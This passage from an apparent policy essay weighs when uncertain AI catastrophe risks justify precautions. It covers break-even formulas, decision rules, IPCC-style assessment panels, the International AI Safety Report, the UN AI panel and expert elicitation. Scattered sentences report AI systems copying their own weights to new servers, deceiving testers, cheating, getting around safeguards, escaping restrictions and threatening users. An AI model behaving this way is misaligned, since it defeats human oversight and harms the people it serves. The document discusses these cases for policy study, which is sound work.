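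Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculates how much sunk costs can raise the threshold for acting. In his basic model, a society can pay once to end its emissions for good, while the harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time. Without uncertainty, it should act when the harm from one more unit, added up over the future, equals the cost of preventing it. With uncertainty, the harm must be γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If the harm has no trend and swings by about 20 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent, γ is 2 and the harm must be twice the cost. With swings of 40 percent, it must be about 3.7 times the cost.

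Damage in the model accumulates smoothly, and the society can stop adding to it at any time. A sudden catastrophe leaves no such opportunity, so the result doesn't prove, as a skeptic might claim, that uncertainty is a reason to wait. Pindyck also reports a result from Charles Kolstad's model, in which pollution never disperses. Faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if controls involve no sunk cost, but it could be a reason to pollute either more or less if part of their cost is sunk.

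Economists have rarely measured option value, and the results the OECD collects vary. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, option value mattered much less than basic questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, researchers asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for deciding now rather than a year later was more than 75 percent of what they would pay.

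The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Delay gains nothing if more time will not resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because researchers learn what a model can do by building and testing it. A halt to all development would therefore slow some of the learning. A rule that requires tests would speed learning up.

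Governments can also make their own measures easier to reverse. If the government could recover half the cost of the pause once the hypothesis proved false, the break-even probability would fall from 67 to 50 percent. An exit condition can have that effect, provided ending the pause restores what it interrupted.

### Decisions without usable probabilities

The formula needs a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no meaningful one for the risk from human-level AI. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions like casino bets with known odds.

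One alternative is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two scenarios occurs. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. It would do so even if the second option were known to have a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

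The philosopher Gardiner (2004) therefore restricts the rule to certain situations, using criteria from John Rawls. With a fourth condition that he set out in 2006, they are:

1. nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, or there is good reason to doubt the estimates;
2. the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
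4. the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the original three conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and the probability of abrupt change is unknown. The estimated cost of stabilizing emissions was about 2 percent of world production, which he thinks is little to give up compared with a catastrophe.

For AI, the fourth condition sets much the same requirement as the bar for a live possibility. Whether the second condition holds depends on the measure. Hardly anyone would miss the $200 million that the testing program costs, but people waiting for a new treatment would care a great deal about what they lost in a long halt. Gardiner's conditions therefore support precautions against AI catastrophes that require small sacrifices much better than those that require large ones, as the formula also implies.

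The second condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, but few AI safeguards guarantee anything. In an example from Hansson, a lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, whether it will recover by itself, or whether it will die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. The worst outcome, a dead lake and sick animals, can happen only if someone adds the chemical, so following maximin means doing nothing. Maximin likewise rules out a testing program that might miss a dangerous model, because the worst case is then the catastrophe plus the cost of the tests.

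Minimax regret, a rival rule, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. It favors treating the lake, because doing nothing would be the bigger mistake if the chemical would have worked. The two rules also disagree in the invented AI example, if the measure is sure to avert its 40 percent. Maximin supports any measure that costs less than $40 billion, while minimax regret supports only those that cost less than $20 billion. Neither limit changes if the danger becomes a thousand times less likely, which is a good reason to use these rules only when probabilities are unavailable.

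Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions describe easy cases. Many decision rules recommend a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so these cases don't show what to do when the precaution is costly or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule.

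*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that people should assume unfavorable probabilities when the real ones are unclear. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight however clear the probabilities are. Someone who favors restrictions on AI only for the first reason should support relaxing them if good estimates later show that the risk is low, while someone who accepts the second may still want to keep them.

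### Precautions with risks of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions can also cause harm, which people overlook because they tend to focus on one threat at a time. Steel describes the resulting dilemma for the precautionary principle. If the principle means only that uncertainty does not justify inaction, it is true but trivial. If it requires precautions against every plausible and serious threat, it will often rule out those same precautions, because they can pose such threats too.

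When probabilities are available, C should include the expected harm from the measure itself. Suppose the $20 billion pause has a 10 percent chance of handing the lead to a careless foreign developer, at an extra loss of $100 billion. That adds $10 billion to the pause's cost and raises its break-even from 67 to 86 percent, so Sunstein's objection is serious there. The objection is minor for the $200 million testing program, where a 1 percent chance of delaying the response to an epidemic, at a loss of $10 billion, would raise the break-even only from 1 to 1.5 percent.

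Without probabilities, setting a threshold for which dangers count does not solve the problem, because the danger from the precaution may also meet it. Steel therefore requires consistency and efficiency. In his terms, a version of the precautionary principle specifies how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a given precaution. Consistency means that the version recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it. For example, if no version can consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle cannot justify it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

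A rule against anything that could realistically contribute to a catastrophe might ban advanced AI. But if experts also find it realistic that the ban would lead to a catastrophe, by leaving the technology to the least careful developers, the rule forbids the ban too. A duty to test models before release would probably avoid this problem, since it is hard to find a realistic path from testing to disaster. This consistency test is fair to both sides because critics of a precaution must meet the same standard of evidence as its supporters. Efficiency should be considered only after deciding how much safety the measure must provide, because the least burdensome precaution usually does almost nothing. Steel therefore starts from a safety target and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that still gives a consistent rule.

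### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow by magic. The victim does not believe him, so the stranger promises a bigger fortune. If the victim multiplies probabilities by payoffs and never quite rules the story out, a large enough promise will persuade the victim to hand over the wallet.

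One weakness of the break-even formula is that the required probability falls toward zero as the loss grows. Critics of AI policy can fairly cite human extinction as an example. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at a crude $1 million puts the loss at $8 quadrillion, without counting future generations. The pause then breaks even at a probability of about one in 80,000 and the testing program at one in 8 million, two probabilities that no evidence about AI could distinguish.

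The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a precautionary rule that eliminates any option with a nonzero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Applied literally to AI, it would probably eliminate both development and a ban, leaving no option.

The best defense is to apply the bar before using the formula. The mugger offers no evidence except his own word, and another stranger could just as easily promise a fortune to people who keep their wallets. A hypothesis with no more support than that is not a live possibility, however large the loss, and doesn't belong in the calculation. It also helps to assign lower probabilities to more extreme claims. An experiment in which a model copies its own files is some evidence that agents could escape a company's control, but much weaker evidence that they could kill everyone. The probability estimated for escape therefore shouldn't be used in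 the formula with the loss from everyone dying.

This does not fully solve the problem. A hypothesis can pass the bar on real evidence and still have a catastrophic version whose probability is a guess. In such cases it is safer to ask whether the smaller losses that people can estimate would justify the measure on their own. A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss is enough to justify the testing program, without any appeal to extinction. A halt that is worthwhile only because of a one-in-80,000 chance of extinction has no such support, and skeptics are right to be suspicious of it.

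### Too many dangers

Even with a bar, more possibilities may qualify than a government can respond to. Suppose it faces fifty, each with a probability of 2 percent and a program that costs $200 million, and the other figures stay the same. Acting on all fifty costs $10 billion and saves about $20 billion on average, so every program is worth its price. But on average only one of the fifty dangers is real. The other 49 programs will look like money wasted on false alarms, and politicians will struggle to defend them.

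The fifty programs also compete with other uses of the money. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues against spending on AI risk without evidence because people could act on another problem with evidence instead. The formula can account for this. If a ministry could save five dollars elsewhere with every dollar, it should count the $200 million program as costing $1 billion, which raises the break-even from 1 to about 5 percent. A commenter replies that better evidence for one cause does not show that it does more good than the other. The commenter accepts that people should shrink very uncertain estimates toward more ordinary values, and thinks many AI safety advocates fail to do so.

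One measure can also protect against several dangers. Finnish government policy is to keep critical functions running in any crisis, foreseen or not. The post, written by a resident of Finland, supports applying that policy to hypothetical AI threats because the cost is low. Economists who defend minimax regret make a similar case for "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared danger never appears. Securing hospital computers, for instance, helps protect them from both AI agents and teenage hackers.

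Steel reviewed cases that critics have cited as excessive precaution to see whether governments respond to too many dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, many of these cases led to no regulation, and the rules that did follow were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in response to real threats, by contrast, often led to serious and lasting harm. Steel thinks there is a bias toward delay when an influential party gains in the short term from an activity whose harm is uncertain or distant. That description fits AI companies well. But his evidence comes from environmental and health policy, and the harm from too much caution is harder to see because nobody records the inventions that a rule prevented.

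### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, like Governor Newsom in his veto of SB 1047, wanted AI policy to rest on science. They wrote in a 2024 article, which Casper and colleagues quote, that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want "highly committal policy". The formula supports this, because an expensive measure that is hard to reverse needs a high probability to justify it.

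Casper and colleagues reply that a government that waits for evidence may not get it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from them. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues cite a guide for businesses which warns that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opponent in court. A good record doesn't prove much either, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth.

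Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. Food law has both kinds, such as bans on ingredients and requirements for nutrition labels, respectively. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Their list of 15 goals includes registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, records of how to shut a system down, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

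The formula can show what such a rule is worth. Suppose a reporting duty costs $200 million and averts no harm itself, but brings evidence sooner, cutting the chance that harm comes first from 50 to 30 percent. The government puts the probability of the danger at 10 percent, far too low to justify the $20 billion pause, but would order the pause if decisive evidence appeared. If the danger is real, the duty makes a timely pause 20 percentage points more likely, and a timely pause saves $40 billion at a cost of $20 billion, for a net gain of $20 billion. The duty is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 billion, or $400 million, which is twice its cost. A government that considered only pausing now or waiting would miss this option, which breaks even at a probability of 5 percent.

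The result depends on the rule producing useful evidence. If the reports lower the chance of harm coming first by only five percentage points, the duty is worth $100 million and is a waste of money at the same 10 percent. Casper and colleagues largely assume the benefit. They say the downside of registering models above a certain size is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible beside the risks. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take time and require companies to open their systems to outsiders. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments.

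Some opponents worry that reports will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues agree that they could, but only because the information had persuaded policymakers, and they say a democracy should not be denied information to prevent that. A company might still object that officials can misread a frightening report. Calls for more evidence can be a way to stall, as they were for the tobacco industry, but that does not make every such call insincere.

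The two camps differ less on policy than their slogans suggest. By 2025 Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, collect reports of harm and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Much of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list. Bommasani's group also favored if-then rules, much as Karnofsky does.

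The post on evidence-based argument sets a stricter standard, counting only rigorous studies that other researchers have scrutinized and replicated. It faults the *International AI Safety Report* for writing about "impending risk" while admitting that evidence is limited. The commenter answers that leaving things as they are is also a decision, with no better evidence behind it. Both support research, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The commenter would require companies that train the largest models to undergo independent audits. The post supports some AI policies but argues that drastic action on AI needs more evidence, and it calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

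## Assessment panels on the IPCC model

A ministry that wants to use the break-even formula, or only to know whether it can dismiss a danger, needs someone to assess the evidence. On climate change, governments get that assessment from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. The IPCC recruits scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. Its member governments then agree on a summary of the scientists' findings.

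### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2018), work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. This gives them influence before anyone has written a chapter. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes objected to the term "fossil fuel".

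Governments and observer organizations also nominate the authors. An elected bureau of experts chooses from the nominees, aiming for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and at least one author from a developing country. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. Where experts disagree and both views have significant scientific support, the authors must describe both and give the arguments for each.

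Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks for the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The last step is the Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that delegates talk until they agree rather than vote, and that the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. By contrast, governments "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through each line. But the summary's wording can still lead to changes in the chapters. Once governments have accepted the chapters, authors may make only minor corrections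 and changes that keep them consistent with the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets diplomats haggle over science, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily deny it later. Bommasani cites research that found the approved summary has a "perceived binding force" in climate negotiations. A trigger rule could use this force, because governments that dislike the measure would already have agreed to the finding that triggers it.

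### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. These are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They use a likelihood term only if they can estimate a probability, and normally only if their confidence is high. "Low confidence" therefore describes the state of knowledge, not the probability of the event, though a hurried reader may take it to mean that the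 event is improbable.

When scientists understand a danger poorly, IPCC authors can often use only the confidence scale. In their 2021 report, for example, they had medium confidence that the system of Atlantic currents that warms Europe would not suddenly collapse before 2100. The wording is honest, but an official who needs a number for p can't get one from it.

The ten experts' disagreement about an AI agent that resists shutdown would cause the same difficulty. Their estimates ran from 3 to 90 percent, so a panel following the IPCC's rules would record low agreement, report low confidence and probably give no likelihood at all. If the panel instead adopted the six skeptics' view and called the event "unlikely", that term would cover everything from 0 to 33 percent, while the $200 million testing program breaks even at 1 percent. Even "very unlikely" would leave open whether the program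 was worth its price, because the scale is coarsest at the low probabilities that decide whether cheap precautions are justified.

Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty, authors should also reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and explain why they are including them. Without a filter like this, the summary would fill up with speculation. But to decide what is of major concern, authors have to consider what is at stake, so they have already begun to weigh consequences, if only to decide what to include.

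### Who weighs the cost of delay

The Summary for Policymakers must be relevant to policy but neutral about it. IPCC authors may therefore report the consequences of waiting, but they may not conclude that governments should cut emissions now. In 2014, for example, they found that putting off further cuts until 2030 would make the later transition substantially harder. The panel can estimate the quantities in the break-even formula, but comparing them is up to governments.

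This division of labor makes it awkward for a panel to find that a catastrophe is a live possibility. Whether the evidence excludes the catastrophe is a scientific question, but whether ignoring it would be irresponsible depends partly on how much risk a society should run, which a strictly neutral panel can't judge. One solution is for governments to decide in advance how to respond to the panel's findings. A law could require developers to run certain tests if the panel reports, even with low confidence, that a specified catastrophe is impossible to exclude. The scientists would then report only on the evidence.

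The drawback is that every delegate would know what action the phrase "low confidence" would trigger, and line-by-line approval would give each of them a chance to remove it. A trigger based on a text that governments do not edit would be safer.

### Whether consensus plays down the worst cases

The best-known evidence that it does concerns sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, depending on emissions. Its 2001 report had given 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100, so the worst case seemed to have improved. Glaciologists were not reassured, because glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had begun flowing faster into the sea. The models of the time could not reproduce this, so the IPCC left any further acceleration out of the range. The 2007 report disclosed the omission, but its caveats are harder to quote than the range. It said that the upper figures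 would rise by 10 to 20 centimeters if the flow sped up in step with warming, and that the IPCC could not rule out a larger increase. It also explained that the 2001 range would have been similar if the IPCC had treated uncertainty the same way in both reports.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) concluded from the case that authors under pressure to agree converge on what their models can quantify and set aside processes the models handle badly, even when those could do the most damage. The paper called for panels to explore uncertainty more fully, using observations, evidence from past climates and the judgments of individual experts alongside the models. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, accepts the criticism and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so seeking consensus would play down those risks the most.

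Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes, including sea-level rise. They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and skepticism. Scientists may look alarmist if they predict a disaster that never comes, but merely careful if they underestimate a real danger.

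Brysse and colleagues discussed selected cases rather than a random sample of predictions, and they acknowledged that overestimates also occur, though less often. Oppenheimer co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

The IPCC has also overstated dangers. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. The world has warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade since, partly because greenhouse gases increased less than expected. In 2007 a chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report rather than peer-reviewed research, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. No delegate had examined the claim line by line because it was not in the summary. An independent review that year also found that IPCC authors had expressed high confidence in some statements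 with little evidence. The IPCC now has a protocol for correcting errors.

Since then the IPCC has changed how it reports extremes. The 2010 guidance tells authors that unlikely outcomes with severe consequences can matter a great deal to decisions, and warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. The 2021 report put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 63 to 101 centimeters if emissions are very high. Its summary added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 meters "cannot be ruled out" because scientists understand ice sheets poorly.

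Governments approved that sentence in a line-by-line review. It comes close to agreement on possibility, since a delegate or scientist who expects a rise of 70 centimeters can still accept it. So the IPCC's procedure can include the worst cases. But this wording reached the summary 14 years after the dispute over the 2007 range. That delay may be tolerable for sea level, which rises by a few millimeters a year.

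### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, the closest counterpart for AI, goes through much of the same kind of review as an IPCC report, but governments do not approve its text. More than 30 writers led by Yoshua Bengio draft it. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including the EU and the OECD, gives technical feedback only. Other researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment. The writers decide which comments to adopt, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments and companies therefore cannot veto any of the text, but they also have not endorsed it.

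Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report experts' disagreement about loss of control without resolving it. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to merit attention, given how severe they could be. The chapter then discusses capabilities, behavior and deployment separately, which helps a reader see where two experts disagree. For example, one may doubt that agents will ever be able to carry out long plans, while another may doubt only that anyone would let them run a power grid.

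That chapter describes the evidence in ordinary words rather than grading it on an IPCC-style scale, and it keeps laboratory results apart from real use. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its own code and weights. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. The chapter concludes that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Readers learn a good deal about the evidence but can't tell whether the writers would put the probability of loss of control by 2030 at 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

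Read literally, the sentence about experts attributes the view that loss of control merits attention to only one camp, so it does not record agreement that loss of control is possible. At the end of the chapter, however, the writers themselves state that policymakers working on the problem must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain. That is almost a finding that the risk is a real possibility, in a document that makes no policy recommendations. Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, so skeptics at least had a chance to object. But contributors do not necessarily endorse every sentence, and the text does not show that the two men agreed with this one.

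The paper also admits that it can't say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are warranted. Nobody has set that threshold, and more experiments alone will not settle it.

Bengio speaks more strongly for himself than in the assessment he chairs. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the February edition, he said that people could no longer be "in total denial" about concerns that had until recently been theoretical. In September, he told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat. The gap might be an example of least drama, with a group watering down its chair's warning. It might equally show that review worked, by keeping one man's opinion out of a shared assessment. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of their restrictions between the February edition and the September speech, so the two rest on different evidence.

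### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. It appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, drawing them from all five of the UN's regional groups. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. Bengio chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must produce a summary report each year that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it may issue briefs on particular topics in between. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it can't judge whether the conditions of a trigger rule have been met on subjects such as autonomous weapons or a state's biological weapons program.

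The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026, four months after it first met. Its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They had full discretion over the text, which they describe as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

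The preliminary report does not seem to err on the side of least drama. In its main passage on loss of control, the panel states that the risk grows "significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't adequately manage it. The panel gives no probability or level of confidence for either claim. IPCC authors would have had to state how much evidence supported "significantly" and how far experts agreed. The passage also omits the skeptics' case, although the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. The same section calls agentic AI a change that "demands action", which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to prescribe.

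The panel is more guarded about biological and chemical weapons. It lists their malicious use by non-state groups among the topics on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. A skeptic could agree with that assessment, but it is harder to tell whether it would meet a threshold for action, because the panel does not say if the gap in knowledge is a reason to act or to wait.

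At the launch, Bengio said in a statement quoted by Xinhua that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Almost nobody could dispute this, but the claim is weak because it is also true of synthetic biology. The panel's evidence that agents sometimes deceive their testers does more to set AI apart. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was left to weigh the findings, and he told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to UN News. He could draw that conclusion because the panel's mandate did not bind him.

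### Building consensus at a conference

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, thinks something is still missing. He separates three tasks: generating evidence, synthesizing it, and forming a consensus about it. Researchers and companies do the first, and the *International AI Safety Report* does the second well. In 2025, before the UN panel had formed, he found no body doing the third. His candidate was NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposed three trials:

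- a working group that would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference;
- a special track for papers that survey experts' views, pool conflicting results or develop if-then rules;
- public debates on disputed topics, with surveys of researchers before and after.

The surveys would add the most to a trigger rule because they would show how many experts hold each view, whereas a panel of 40 can only report that experts disagree. Skeptics could also be asked whether a government would be irresponsible to ignore a hypothesis they think is false. Repeating the question after a debate would show whether hearing the other side's arguments had changed anyone's answer.

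Bommasani defines consensus as general agreement that builds up with rigorous evidence, which is agreement on what is true. He would start with two modest topics: which tests of AI models researchers should trust, and which models a law should cover, for instance those whose training takes more than a set amount of computing. Agreement on these would help with the details of a trigger rule, such as how evaluators establish that a model has a dangerous capability. It would not settle whether the danger is a live possibility, and Bommasani does not propose asking that question.

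He expects some researchers to object that politics does not belong at a scientific conference, and answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and has often widened its scope. He expects others to say that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who differ about which risks matter most can still agree that better measurement is needed. He is less persuasive on independence. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the outcome, but thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. However, it is harder for an industry to step aside from a survey of its own field than for a reviewer to step aside from one paper. Attendees also tend to be people who build AI, and they may know little about growing a pathogen.

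### Assessment cycles and model releases

In its first 37 years, the IPCC completed six main reports, about one every six years. Bengio and colleagues found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would more than triple in one year and increase more than a thousandfold in six. The trend may not last that long, but a panel could fall behind much sooner. At the same rate, task length would grow by over 40 percent during two eight-week reviews alone.

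The *International AI Safety Report* appears about once a year, which its writers soon found too slow. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced a shorter update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The report's first edition had come out in January, and by August the best systems could manage software tasks of over two hours, up from about 40 minutes. In November, Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025) added a second update, on safeguards and risk management, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

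Even four months is long enough that a finding about "current systems" can be out of date before most officials have read it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, eight days after the UN panel published its report. *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered the release together with new models from SpaceXAI and Meta (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

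Faster panels have to give something up. The UN panel saved time by publishing before it consulted outside experts, and neither AI panel requires government approval, which is the IPCC's strongest means of committing doubters to its findings. A better compromise may be to use the slow procedure only for questions whose answers change slowly. A panel could spend a year agreeing on the hypothesis, the threshold and which tests count, then leave a small standing group to apply them to each new model within weeks. The UN panel can already issue briefs between its annual reports, and it published its account of the summer's incident with OpenAI's agents without waiting for 2027.

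### Slow science and fast AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, asks whether scientific consensus can arrive in time. In a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she compares science to a court. Judges exclude even informative rumors about a defendant, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. Scientists similarly require peer review and reproducible results, so as a group they reach the truth later than some individuals do. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. By Cotra's reckoning, scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus, and the first IPCC report appeared 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

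She still defends these norms because they let people with different starting assumptions and conflicting interests agree. She expects that if governments felt free to act on weaker evidence, they would more often ban vaccines than regulate AI thoughtfully. She therefore sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, although she disagrees with them about the danger.

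But she also thinks the same norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than careful research can describe it. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down slightly. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from later that year, the design failed. Programmers did not want to be assigned their usual tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed the work they did.

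Cotra is still hopeful. Ten or fifteen years ago people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, questions that have since been settled. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She writes that the evidence will never be as solid as it is for tobacco and lung cancer, but that rapid progress in AI could also speed up scientific consensus, in time to support serious technical standards.

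Her hope depends on researchers agreeing about what the new evidence means, and more evidence does not guarantee that they will. A skeptic can accept every example of an agent cheating on a test and still doubt that a future agent could escape all human control. If so, agreement that the risks are real may come too late, even though evidence arrives quickly. Skeptics can more easily agree that the risks are possible.

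Lowering the requirement this way invites the abuse that Cotra fears, since opponents of vaccines also appeal to possibilities. The safeguard is that skeptics must agree that governments can't responsibly dismiss the risk. Experts who think vaccines don't cause autism also think governments can responsibly dismiss the idea, so it would fail the test. Loss of control would pass only if the experts who doubt it said that governments can't dismiss it, and neither AI panel has yet asked them this and published the answers.

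## Structured expert elicitation and what AI skeptics concede

In structured expert elicitation, an analyst asks each expert separately for numerical estimates, under rules fixed in advance, and keeps the individual answers on record even if they are later combined. A ministry can then see how far apart the experts are and how low the skeptics' estimates are. An assessment panel, by contrast, publishes what its members can all agree to, so when they disagree about a danger, a ministry may learn little except that they disagree.

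### Testing experts on questions with known answers

According to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the classical model is the best-known method that also tests the experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the 1980s. Experts answer the ministry's questions and a set of seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. In one elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

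For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The analyst uses the answers to the seed questions to set each expert's weight:

weight = calibration × informativeness.

Calibration measures whether the expert's percentages were accurate. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true answer 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If p is the expected share for a bin, s is the share of true answers that fell in it, and N is the number of seed questions, the analyst computes 2N times the sum of s·ln(s/p) over the four bins. The result is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score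 is the probability that an expert with accurate percentages would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions and the true values land 0, 5, 4 and 1 times in the four bins. A's calibration is about 0.68. Expert B is more confident and gives ranges half as wide, and the true values land 2, 3, 2 and 3 times. Half of them fall outside ranges that should have held 90 percent, so B's calibration is about 0.014. The narrower ranges roughly double the informativeness score, say from 1 for A to 2 for B. Multiplying calibration by informativeness gives 0.68 for A and 0.028 for B, so A gets 96 percent of the weight. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, and if it were 0.05, B would get no weight.

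*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) checked the method against 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts gave percentages that a standard test would reject as inaccurate. The authors calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, though calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

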